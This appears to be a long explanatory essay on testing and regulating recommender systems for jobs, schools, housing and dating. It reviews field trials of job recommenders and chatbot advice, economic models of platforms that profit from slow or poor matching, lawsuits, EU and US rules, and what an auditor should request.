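The Swedish recommender learned only from clicks. It found people who had looked at the same advertisements in the past and suggested vacancies that one had viewed and the other had not. Treated users clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often than control users did, but they clicked slightly less on others, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. An operator that reported only the 44% would have greatly exaggerated what the system did. Employment was 0.65% higher in the 2023 draft and 0.6% higher in a later summary, *How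 can traditional AI improve search and matching?*

This is the best evidence that a recommender trained on clicks can help people with a life decision. Clicks may mislead less here because the system used them to find overlooked vacancies, and the public body that ran it earned nothing from keeping people on the site. As in the Swiss refugee trial, the employment register can't show whether people liked their jobs, and six months is too short to show whether they stayed. The employment service had permission to link its users to their records in the register for research, but under the usual reading of European data protection law it could not use those records to run the recommender. An operator may therefore be able to test its recommender against outcomes that it can't use for training.

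Bob Emploi used rich data from the French employment service to suggest occupations and places, and sent reminders and encouragement. Of the people invited to use it, 27.2% created an account or attended the meeting, compared with 0.2% of the control group. The invitations made no detectable difference to employment at any point in 18 months. Ben Dhia and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share of invited people who found any work. Because only about 27% of them responded to the invitation, the data are still consistent with a gain of up to 0.4/0.27, or about 1.5 percentage points, among those who did.

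Like other job seekers, most of these people were too optimistic. In the control group, 69.3% took longer to find work than they had expected. Bob Emploi assessed each user's prospects but didn't lower that figure. A job board that just tells people their odds, to help them set a realistic reservation value, may therefore change little. Bob Emploi didn't improve well-being either, but that finding comes from a survey that only 22.3% of the sample answered, whereas the employment records covered everyone.

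In an explanation published by AMSE (2022), the Aix-Marseille economics school where one of them worked, the researchers suggest that recommending new sectors and locations may not be enough, and that sites that connect people with actual vacancies may do better. The other two trials fit this explanation, since both named particular employers or jobs. But the three trials also differed in country, year and how strongly people were encouraged to use the service, so they can't confirm it.

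### When one person's gain is another's loss

A trial can show a gain even when the recommender creates no jobs. Suppose 1,000 job seekers compete for 200 jobs, and half of them get recommendations. If 110 of those 500 find work, compared with 90 of the others, the trial shows a rise from 18% to 22%. But 200 people would have been hired without the recommender too. The recipients took 10 jobs that others would have got, which economists call displacement.

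To detect it, researchers need some markets where nobody gets recommendations, and they need to vary the share of people who get them in the others. The table continues the example, with the number of jobs fixed at 200 and each recipient 22% more likely to be hired than each non-recipient.

| Share of job seekers who get recommendations | Recipients who find work | Others who find work | Everyone |
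|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 25% | 23.2% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 20.4% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Within each market, recipients do about 4 points better than their neighbors, but their advantage over people in untouched markets nearly disappears once most people have the recommender. If the recommender had instead filled jobs that would have stayed vacant, the last column would rise with the share of recipients.

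Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this kind of design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to test personal job counselling for educated young people in 235 French labor markets. After eight months, those offered counselling were more likely to have a stable job. The gain later faded, and part of it came from jobs that young people who weren't offered counselling would otherwise have got. Behaghel and colleagues report that a trial by Altmann and co-authors found similar harm to others when most job seekers in a market received information about vacancies.

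The Swedish trial found less displacement. Le Barbanchon and colleagues also randomly assigned 605,000 vacancies, so that some never appeared in anyone's recommendations, and they left out some local markets. Control users were 1.5% less likely to be employed in the recommended jobs than in the others. This suggests slightly tougher competition for those jobs, but it accounted for only a small part of the overall result. Behaghel and colleagues tried to measure crowding by recommending some firms about twice as often as others. Too few people applied for this to make much difference, and their estimates are imprecise.

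A larger French trial should give a clearer answer. According to Nathan (2025), in *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France*, the official registration of the trial, it divides the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region into 3,060 micro-markets, each combining related occupations and areas. The researchers built these so that people would seldom apply outside their own market, because applications that cross the boundary carry the effect of the recommender into the markets meant for comparison. They then sorted the markets into 765 sets of four similar ones. Within each set, chance decides which market gets which treatment:

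- no recommendations
- recommendations from Vadore, the team's algorithm for predicting hires, for 25% of job seekers
- Vadore recommendations for 90% of job seekers
- recommendations from the employment service's existing system for 25% of job seekers.

People in the treated groups receive ten vacancies by email every week. Half are the best available, and the other half are among the best that they haven't seen in earlier emails. The emails go to 25% of job seekers in some markets, 90% in others, and none in the rest. Comparing the people who get no emails in the first two kinds of market with people in the third will show whether the recommendations took jobs from others. The plan involves about 500,000 job seekers, though only about a tenth of those in the 90% markets will get no emails.

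The registered outcomes go well beyond clicks to include pay, time in work, jobs that last more than six months, and a measure of job quality, which the team plans to base on short surveys of people who found work. But the registration lists eleven main outcomes. If they were unrelated and none of them truly changed, a comparison would still have a 43% chance of a significant result on at least one. The outcomes are in fact closely related, so the risk is lower, but the team will have to say which matters most. The team also registered the trial in March 2025, a month after the emails began.

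The emails were due to run until the end of 2025, and the registration, which contains no results, gives 31 December 2026 as the trial's end date. The Vadore team describes the trial as under way on its page, *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, and says it also plans to test recommenders designed to avoid congestion. The results will cover less than two years, so they can show whether a job lasted six months but not whether the person who took it had a better career.

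### Warnings for school applicants

School admissions suit this kind of testing because a public authority sees every application and knows where each child goes. In Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, families submit a ranked list of schools, and many underestimate the risk that none of them will have a place for their child. In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022) studied a platform that calculated this risk from each family's list and warned the family when it was high.

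About 22% of families warned that they were at high risk of getting no place responded by adding schools. This reduced their risk by 58%. Their children also enrolled in schools whose record of raising test scores was 0.1 standard deviations better. Arteaga and colleagues estimated these effects with a randomized trial and by comparing families just above the risk level that triggered a warning with otherwise almost identical families just below it.

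The warning worked, but Bob Emploi's assessment of job prospects did not. One likely reason is that families got the warning while they were choosing schools and could act on it immediately by adding another. Overconfidence also leads parents to stop looking too soon, rather than hold out too long as job seekers do, and parents can't add schools to their list after the deadline.

However, a school's past record is only an early measure. The study did not track whether these children finished school or found good work, or whether their families came to regret a long bus journey. An authority that kept the list of who received a warning could find out how the children did in ten years by linking it to exam and employment records.

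Trials of college advice have been more discouraging. Caroline Hoxby and Sarah Turner found that inexpensive mailings about colleges and their costs led more high-achieving students from poor families to attend selective colleges. *A National-Level Informational Experiment to Promote Enrollment in Selective Colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2021) later reported a trial of similar materials with about 785,000 students. Enrollment patterns did not change, except for a very small rise in the quality of the colleges that Black and Hispanic students attended. The larger trial covered a much broader group of students, so it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. But an operator shouldn't assume that a success with a few thousand carefully chosen users will hold for everyone.

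### Letting a coin decide

An operator can't ethically choose users at random and tell them to get divorced. The economist Steven Levitt got around this problem by recruiting people who were already undecided. *Heads or Tails* (2021) describes his website, where more than 20,000 people tossed a virtual coin over questions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Heads meant they should make the change, and tails meant they should leave things as they were.

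People were free to ignore the coin, but those who got heads were about 25% more likely to report making the change. Among people facing important decisions, those who got heads were also happier six months later and more satisfied with their decision. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes.

His comparison is sound because it groups people by how the coin landed rather than by what they did. People who leave a job may have better prospects than those who stay, but people with good and bad prospects were equally likely to get heads. For decisions of this size, this is as close as anyone has come to measuring Y(a) − Y(b), the difference between how someone's life goes after one choice and how it would have gone after the other.

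The result applies to a narrow group, though. The participants volunteered, many of them through the *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and were so undecided that a coin could sway them. Someone who is sure she wants to stay married learns nothing from their results. Participants also reported their own happiness, and a person who has just given up a career has good reason to tell herself and a researcher that it was worth it. Levitt tried to check such answers by asking participants to name a friend or relative he could also survey. Many people didn't complete the later surveys, and those who felt worst about their decision may have been the least willing to reply.

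Six months is also a short time to judge a separation or resignation. The relief of leaving may fade, or someone who is still lonely and looking for work at six months may be much happier after three years. We can't tell from the experiment which is more common.

An operator can use Levitt's idea without telling people what to decide. When a job board's model scores two vacancies almost equally for a user, the board loses little by choosing at random which to show first. Some people will take a job because it was shown first. Over many thousands of these ties, the board can compare what happened to people who saw one kind of job first with what happened to those who saw the other, and learn which kinds of job suit which kinds of people. As in Levitt's study, the results would cover only close decisions, but those are the ones a recommendation is most likely to affect.

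### Experiments on advice from chatbots

Trials of chatbot advice are easier to run because researchers can recruit volunteers online and start within days. In a UK AI Security Institute trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being over a group that chatted about hobbies. They also varied how the chatbot behaved. When it had personal information about the user, 77.7% of people reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it had none, and the first group also reported higher well-being weeks later. People who talked about their careers were less likely to follow the advice (64.8%) than those who talked about their health (73.0%).

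About 95% of participants completed the follow-up, so dropout explains little of the result. But the trial tested a somewhat safer adviser than the public product, because a filter caught potentially harmful messages and had the model rewrite them. Without the filter, about one participant in a hundred would have seen at least one such message.

A larger version followed in 2026, with 6,474 British adults and three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro), as Yamashita (山下, 2026) reports in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動*, an article for the Japanese news site ITmedia. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of those who sought advice said they had followed it, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later.

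The new version also shows why a test should count everyone, not only those who followed the advice. People who said they had followed the advice reported a rise in well-being, but so did people in the hobby group who followed suggestions about their hobbies. A company could present the first result as proof that its advice works, but perhaps people who are starting to feel better are more likely to act on any suggestion.

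Saying that you followed advice is also weaker evidence than doing something that requires a sacrifice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, though also more sycophantic. Donations were the same in all three groups. A donation is a much smaller decision than a change of career, but the experiment shows that people can be impressed by an adviser without acting differently.

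Momentary reactions can mislead in another way. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt better during conversations with a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with them than with one designed to avoid it. The boost shrank over repeated sessions and did not improve longer-term well-being. A company that chose between the two by asking users how they felt at the end of each chat would have picked the relationship-seeking version.

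Repeated use matters because people considering a divorce or a move will probably return to a chatbot many times. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model had information about the user from a survey or from earlier conversations. How useful and competent people found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed more with repeated use than with personalization. Seeking advice from the model also affected how willing people said they were to seek it from other people.

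The study excluded anyone who missed a session, so its results describe people willing to come back every day. It also didn't measure what happened in their relationships. The larger British trial could miss effects on relationships or careers even if the researchers traced all 6,474 participants later. Split into two equal groups, that many people would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 12% in the share who had separated or changed career, but not a smaller rise.

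### Following people for five or ten years

The longest of the completed recommender trials above lasted 18 months, and the Swiss test of refugee placement reached three years. An American housing experiment shows how much longer follow-up can change the conclusion. In the 1990s, the Moving to Opportunity program used a lottery to offer poor families vouchers for homes in better-off neighborhoods. Researchers who followed the parents found no clear gain in their earnings. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, later used tax records to follow the children. Those who moved before they were 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group. Children who moved when they were older did not gain and may have lost slightly.

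A property site that judged a recommender by buyers' satisfaction after five years would miss an effect like this. The researchers could find it because they still had the list of who had won the lottery, and tax records covered people who had long since lost touch with the program.

Giving the control group the treatment as soon as a study ends usually weakens a long trial, but this is less of a problem for rare decisions. If a job board tests a ranking for six months and then gives it to everyone, most people in the control group who were looking for work will already have taken a job. The jobs taken during the test will still differ between the two groups, so the board can keep comparing how people in each group fare afterward.

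The difference will shrink, however, as people change jobs, move or separate for unrelated reasons. If a one-point gain falls to a fifth of a point after ten years, and the outcome is as common as before, the test needs 25 times as many people, or 360,000 per group instead of 14,400. A public employment service can enroll that many, but few dating apps can. An app of ordinary size may be able to detect only large effects on marriage or divorce, and will have to use a surrogate index for smaller ones.

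After ten years the operator will have replaced the ranking it tested, so the result will mainly show whether the operator's early measures predicted what happened to people later. The operator needs to know this before it trusts those measures again. It should therefore keep the random assignments, and users' permission to link records, after it deletes the rest of the log.

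## Paying and supervising the operator so that the objective holds

An operator can choose a good objective, test it properly and still abandon it when revenue falls. Most dating apps charge by the month, so they earn twelve times as much from a user who meets her partner after a year as they would if she met the same partner in the first week. Economists have modelled when a company would do better to match people slowly or badly, but there is much less evidence about what real companies do.

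### Profiting from matches that fail

Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024), in *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, model a dating platform with no competitors. People join for free, meet someone, leave the platform together and gradually learn how well they suit each other. Anyone who is disappointed can end the relationship and pay a fee to return. If a share γ of matches lasts, the average user goes through 1/γ − 1 failed matches before one that lasts, so

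profit per user = (1/γ − 1) × fee

With a fee of 10, the platform earns 10 per user when half of its matches last, but only 5 when two-thirds do.

The platform can improve its service by introducing people faster or by learning more about who suits whom. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why it would prefer to introduce people faster. Suppose the partners it suggests are worth between 20 and 100 points to a user, spread evenly, and she loses 2.5 points by waiting for each search. The platform also charges a fee for each search, set to earn it the most. McCall's condition gives her reservation value, with the fee plus the waiting loss as the search cost. In the second row of the table, there is no waiting loss. In the third, the waiting loss is 2.5 points again, but the platform can rule out everyone worth less than 60.

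| Platform | Most profitable fee | Matches that fail | User's net value | Profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11.4 | 41% | 64.2 | 7.9 |
| Faster search | 10.0 | 50% | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| Better information about fit | 5.9 | 35% | 80.0 | 3.2 |

Faster search makes it easier to try again, so users become choosier and more of them return. Better information makes the first partner more likely to be good enough. Both changes help users and lower the fee, but better information cuts the profit by more than half.

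Antler and colleagues prove the profit results for their full model, and prove that fees fall when users are patient enough. They conclude that such a platform has no reason to improve its information about fit, or even to use all the information it has. It would also invest too little in speed, because users get some of the benefit.

These results assume that new users arrive at a constant rate however badly earlier users fared, so a poor reputation doesn't hurt the platform. They also assume that the platform earns its money from returning users, although they still hold if it earns a little from advertising too. Finally, they assume that the platform values a fee paid in ten years as highly as one paid today, which fits short relationships and short jobs better than marriage. Marriages that fail usually take years to do so, and few executives plan that far ahead. For decisions like marriage,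 an operator therefore gains more by prolonging the search than by arranging a match that will fail.

### Recommending people who will say no

Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, studies a platform, again a monopoly, that does stretch out the search. Everyone agrees on who is desirable, and the platform knows how desirable each user is. It decides who meets whom and earns money for each period a user spends searching, from either fees or advertisements.

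In the paper's example, sought-after users have a desirability of 2 and ordinary users have a desirability of 1. Each partner values a match at the product of the two numbers, which is 4 if both are sought-after, 2 if only one is and 1 if neither is. The total value is highest when users match with others of the same desirability.

Suppose three ordinary users join for every sought-after one, and the platform must charge everyone the same fee. If it immediately introduces users of the same type to each other, it can charge 1, the most an ordinary user would pay, and earn 4 from the four users. It can earn more by charging 0.5 per period and arranging many meetings that don't produce couples. Sought-after users meet one another only a quarter of the time and turn down everyone else, so they search for four periods on average and pay 2. Ordinary users meet one another half of the time, so they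 search for two periods on average and pay 1. The platform now earns 5. The couples are the same as before, but everyone has waited longer and the sought-after users have paid twice as much. For other mixes of users, the most profitable rule also produces badly matched couples.

If the platform could charge each user the full value of her match, it would immediately introduce similar users to each other and earn 7, but users would keep none of the gain. In this model, the platform deliberately mismatches users because of limits on what it can charge. As examples of such limits, Gieselmann mentions Apple's $999.99 cap on in-app purchases and people's reluctance to spend a large sum online at once.

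Advertising has a similar effect to a capped fee. Each extra advertisement in a session annoys users more than the last but brings in no more money, so the platform does better by showing a few at a time over many sessions, which requires users to keep searching.

A platform that knows nothing about its users can only introduce them at random, but with enough data it can predict who will turn down whom and deliberately make introductions it expects to fail. A more accurate model of P(match) therefore does not prove that the service is better, because the operator could use it to hide good matches as well as to find them.

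Overconfident users are especially profitable. An ordinary user who believes she is sought-after turns down other ordinary people and keeps paying while she waits for someone who will never accept her, until she gives up. With the numbers above and a 5% chance of dropping out each period, the paper's formula implies that the operator profits from exploiting such users once they make up about 2% of ordinary users. Job seekers also tend to be too optimistic, and an operator that charges them by the month has little reason to correct them.

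### When good matching pays

*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a monopoly, finding that the most profitable platform introduces like to like, even if it can charge people only while they search. This platform doesn't know who is sought-after, so it offers services at different prices and lets people choose. Filling the cheap service with bad matches to sell the expensive one would backfire. If ordinary users on the cheap service meet fewer of their own kind, they must meet more sought-after people, which makes that service more tempting to the customers who were supposed to pay more. Mismatching therefore lowers both the value of the matches and the price the platform can charge for the expensive service.

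The result holds when ordinary users are willing to accept one another, and the model puts no cap on fees. Gieselmann also finds good matching when fees are unlimited, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wittbrodt does not show that users do well, however. The platform may exclude ordinary users, because a cheap service would limit what it could charge the others. If it also controls how often people meet, it may slow the cheap service to make the fast one worth buying. A free dating app that allows only a few likes a day may be doing something similar.

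Competition can push a matchmaker to make better matches, though it doesn't always. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (*Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, 2018) found that matchmakers with more power over prices offer less effective technology when customers value the service highly. Two of the researchers explain why in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* A monopolist loses a lot of money when a customer finds a partner and leaves. A company with strong rivals earns less from each customer, so it loses less when one leaves, and it can attract others by offering a better service.

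However, a matchmaker also needs a large pool of people, and every couple that leaves makes it smaller. This gives even competing companies a reason to hold on to users. Patient customers also weaken competition, because they put up with a cheap, ineffective service until they feel ready to commit.

A monopoly is a plausible assumption for American online dating. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) cites an estimate that Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, had 60% of the market in 2020. The assumption fits job boards less well. Someone looking for work can use several at once, so if one board hides a good vacancy, she may find it on another.

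Word of mouth is a further check, which Antler and colleagues, Gieselmann and Wittbrodt leave out. Suppose an app charges 20 a month and can earn another 60 by delaying a user's match by three months. If each prompt success brings in half a new customer on average, and a customer is worth 150, the delay costs the app 75, more than it earns. But this check works only if the user's friends can tell that the app was slow. Friends who notice a wedding can't know that the app could have introduced the couple in March instead of June. Word of mouth therefore protects people better from an app that never works than from one that takes too long.

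### What is known about real companies

The most direct account of an operator choosing worse technology comes from recruitment. In an INSEAD Knowledge article, researchers report that a senior executive told them his firm's matching technology satisfied clients faster than its sales team could replace them. The firm decided to try something less effective as an experiment. The article doesn't name the firm or give the experiment's result, so this is one second-hand story. The researchers say they are not accusing matchmakers of deliberately providing poor technology, since a company that failed its customers would not last long.

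Many users suspect dating apps of working against them, and researchers have found such suspicions in a collection of 7,043 Tinder reviews. Reviews are good evidence that users distrust the apps but weak evidence about how the apps rank people. A reviewer sees only the people the app showed her, so she can't tell whether a run of bad matches came from the ranking or from a small local pool. The apps also work for many people. In a survey of 500 users by the marketing firm SimpleTexting, 36% said they had found a relationship of at least six months through an app. We can't tell from this whether a different ranking would have led to those relationships sooner.

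Lawsuits could settle the matter by forcing companies to hand over internal documents, but so far they haven't. In February 2024, six users filed a proposed class action against Match Group in California. According to *Tinder, Hinge Lawsuit Claims Dating Apps Are Intentionally Designed to Be Addictive*, they accused the company of advertising apps as "designed to be deleted" while using game-like features to keep subscribers paying. The company called the claims "preposterous," according to Law360's *Oksayan et al v. MatchGroup, Inc*. It also argued that countless people had started relationships through the apps and then deleted them, Top Class Actions reports. The users had agreed to arbitration when they signed up, so the judge sent their claims to arbitration. The court case is now over, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration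 ruling* (2025). The court never decided whether the accusations were true.

A newer case, in New York, is closer to the question of ranking. Match.com advertises that it can connect people with their "most compatible" matches. Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action by a user who says the company doesn't disclose, before people subscribe, that this feature costs extra. The complaint concerns what the company told customers, so even if the user is right, an operator could sell its best recommendations separately without breaking any rule, as long as it disclosed the extra charge.

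Courts have gone further with social media. In June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman's health through addictive design, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that another ruling two months later allowed thousands of similar suits to proceed. These cases show that courts will examine how a company designs its product. But they concern harm from using a service too much, and someone who uses a dating app for only ten minutes a day can still waste two years on bad recommendations.

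### An older adviser with the opposite fault

Estate agents advised people on rare, expensive decisions long before algorithms did, and economists have measured how agents' pay affects their advice. In a 2008 paper, Steven Levitt, who later ran the coin-toss experiment, and Chad Syverson compared nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago suburbs, including some in which agents sold their own homes. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable client homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

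The commission explains why. An American agent might keep about 1.5% of the sale price after sharing the commission with the buyer's agent and the firm. If a home sells for $10,000 more, the seller gets most of the extra money and the agent gets $150, which hardly pays for another week of viewings. The agent therefore has a reason to persuade the client to accept the first reasonable offer. Agents may also look after their own homes better, or be able to afford to wait longer. But the gap was larger where agents knew much more than their clients, which fits the pay explanation.

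An operator paid by subscription has a reason to slow people down, while one paid by commission has a reason to hurry them. If an agent persuades the flat hunter from the earlier example to lower her reservation value from 80 to 60, she loses 5 points of net value and the agent arranges half as many viewings. She may never notice, because she still gets a flat worth 80 on average and finds it quickly.

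### Paying for results

Cui and Hamilton compare a monthly subscription with a contract, in which the user pays one agreed price for the whole search. They prove that a profit-maximizing platform shows people their least likely matches first under a subscription and their most likely matches first under a contract.

In one of their examples, a patient user would value a match at 100 and has two equal batches of candidates. Nobody in one batch suits her. The other takes one period to get through and gives her a 63% chance of a match. If she thinks all the candidates are equally promising, she will pay 50 per period. Her chance of a match is the same whichever batch she sees first, but the platform earns 50 on average if it starts with the good batch and 82 if it starts with the hopeless one.

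She never becomes suspicious in this model, however many hopeless candidates she sees. A real user might cancel after a few bad weeks, so an operator would have to mix in some good candidates. Doing so would limit how long the operator could delay her match, but it would also make the delay harder for her to detect.

A contract earns the platform more and matches more of its users when running costs are low and matching is slow, as Cui and Hamilton think is true of dating apps. But a contract is hard to enforce. If the user pays at the start, the operator then has no reason to help her. If she pays only when she finds a partner, she can avoid paying by deleting the app without reporting the match. Cui and Hamilton suggest working with governments that could check marriage records, but this would miss couples who never marry and would charge people for marrying.

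The matchmaker Selective Search uses contract pricing, selling a fixed number of introductions over a set period. This removes the company's reason to prolong the search, but it earns the same whether or not the introductions are any good.

Match.com once offered something like payment by results, a guarantee of six free months for subscribers who didn't "meet someone special." In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, accused the company of not adequately explaining the many conditions for claiming it. In September 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million, stop misrepresenting guarantees and make cancellation simpler, according to the FTC's *Match Group, Inc*. The guarantee was also an odd remedy, because it gave dissatisfied customers six more months of the service that had failed them.

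Even a genuine success fee rewards the wrong thing if it is paid too early. Suppose a job board can recommend one of two jobs to an applicant. She has a 40% chance of getting the first, and 40% of those who take it are still there after a year. She has a 30% chance of getting the second, and 90% of those who take it are still there after a year. The table shows the board's expected earnings under two payment schemes, each paying up to 1,000.

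| Payment | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 when she is hired | 400 | 300 |
| 250 when she is hired and 750 if she stays a year | 220 | 278 |
| Chance that she is still in the job after a year | 16% | 27% |

The later payment makes the board prefer jobs that are more likely to last. But like any early measure, it can be gamed. For instance, an employer could pay people to stay until the anniversary.

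An operator paid by results can also earn more by choosing easy customers. A job board would sign up experienced nurses, who will soon find work anyway, and avoid people who have been unemployed for two years. To prevent this, whoever pays could compare the board's customers with a randomly chosen group that didn't use it, and pay for the difference in employment. A public employment service could do this when it hires a private job board. An individual can't, because nobody knows what would have happened to her without the service.

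### Public operators and duties of loyalty

A public operator doesn't need subscriptions, which removes the main reason to delay a match. The Swedish recommender that raised employment belonged to a public job board, and Cui and Hamilton point to state-backed dating services in Japan and Singapore. But public bodies have aims of their own. An employment service that pays unemployment benefit saves money whenever someone takes a job, even a bad one. A government worried about falling birth rates may judge a dating service by the number of weddings, including those of couples who would be happier apart. Public ownership therefore makes it easier to adopt a good objective, but somebody still has to choose one and check that the service follows it.

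The law could also require the operator to act in the user's interest, as it requires lawyers to act for their clients and trustees for their beneficiaries. In 2021, the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed such a duty of loyalty for companies that hold people's data. It would forbid these companies from designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them. For a recommender, a judge could ask whether the operator would have shown the user the same list if it earned the same amount whichever option the user chose and however long they searched.

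Lina Khan and David Pozen had criticized a similar idea in 2019, arguing that a company whose profits depend on keeping people engaged can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that a vague duty might delay stricter rules. The evidence on estate agents supports part of this criticism. American agents generally already owe loyalty to the sellers they represent, yet clients' homes sold for less than the agents' own. No client could prove that her agent should have advised her to wait another nine days. A duty of loyalty works best against conduct that leaves a record, such as an instruction to rank candidates by how long they will keep a user subscribed.

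On a dating app or a job board, the operator also has to be loyal to both sides. A cap that stops a popular woman from receiving a hundred likes a day disappoints some of the men who would have liked her, but not every such limit is a betrayal. Restricting choice can be a business strategy and also benefit users, as the eHarmony example suggested. The operator can still promise each person that it won't trade her interests for its own revenue, and that it will tell her about any limits it sets for the sake of other users.

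### Rules on disclosure, choice and audit

The European Union's Digital Services Act already regulates recommenders on online platforms. A platform must explain in its terms of service the main factors that determine its recommendations, why those factors matter, and any options users have for changing them. The Act also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. Small companies are exempt from these rules.

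Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, assess the risks their systems pose to society, and pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can request data from these platforms to study those risks. The first list of these platforms, published in 2023, included LinkedIn but no dating app.

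These rules help less with life decisions than with news or videos. A dating app's operator could truthfully state that its ranking is based on a user's location, preferences and recent activity, without revealing that it uses them to predict who will renew a subscription. A recommender without profiling is also of little use to someone looking for one suitable partner or job among thousands. She would gain more from a choice of objectives, such as "most likely to reply" or "most like the matches that lasted." The yearly audit checks whether a platform has complied with the Act, which doesn't require recommendations to leave anyone better off.

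The European Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act. In a review published in October 2024, it found gaps in how consumer law deals with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter. Easier cancellation would help, because an operator gains less from delay if dissatisfied users can leave in one click. But a rule aimed at compulsive use would not cover an app that people use moderately but that shows them its best candidates last.

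An American proposal came closest to regulating the objective itself. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises brokers and investment advisers, proposed a rule for firms that use predictive analytics and similar technology when they deal with investors. If the technology put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it. Firms objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. The commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

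The idea is worth reviving in a narrower form for recommenders of homes, jobs and partners. A regulator could apply it only to systems that rank options for an individual and whose operator earns more from some rankings than from others. That would exclude the spreadsheet but include a property site that moves a listing up because the seller has paid.

### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor who reads only the published description of a recommender will learn what the operator says about it. To find out what the system rewards, she needs the internal records:

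- The current training target and the weights in the ranking score, with every change over the past two years and the reason for it. Terms that predict renewals, advertising revenue or time on the site need an explanation.
- The results of every experiment on the ranking, including changes that the operator decided not to launch.
- Revenue broken down by how long people have searched without success. Gieselmann cites anecdotal reports that less than a tenth of Tinder's users bring in a disproportionate share of its revenue. If much of a company's income comes from people with almost no chance of a match, it is profiting from their optimism.
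- The targets that decide the bonuses of the people who run the ranking.
- The random assignments from past tests, and whatever the operator knows about how those users fared later.

She can also test directly for delay by using the operator's own model to identify the ten people most likely to match with a given user, then checking the logs for when each first appeared on that user's screen. If users on a free trial see most of their top ten within a week, and paying subscribers wait a month, the operator needs to explain the difference. Delays could have an innocent cause, such as a cap on how often popular people appear, but a cap would delay the same candidates for everyone, regardless of how each user pays.

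A permanent comparison group would provide stronger evidence. The operator could give a small random share of users a ranking based only on their expected surplus, without any commercial terms. If these users find lasting matches more often or sooner than everyone else, the difference measures how much the commercial terms reduce or delay such matches for the others. Because there are so many other users to compare them with, a group of about 7,200 would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 11% in the share who find lasting matches.

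If she could see only one of these records, she would probably learn the most from the experiments. She should look for changes that produced more lasting matches but less revenue, and check how many of them the operator launched. If she finds none, she should ask whether the company has ever measured lasting matches.
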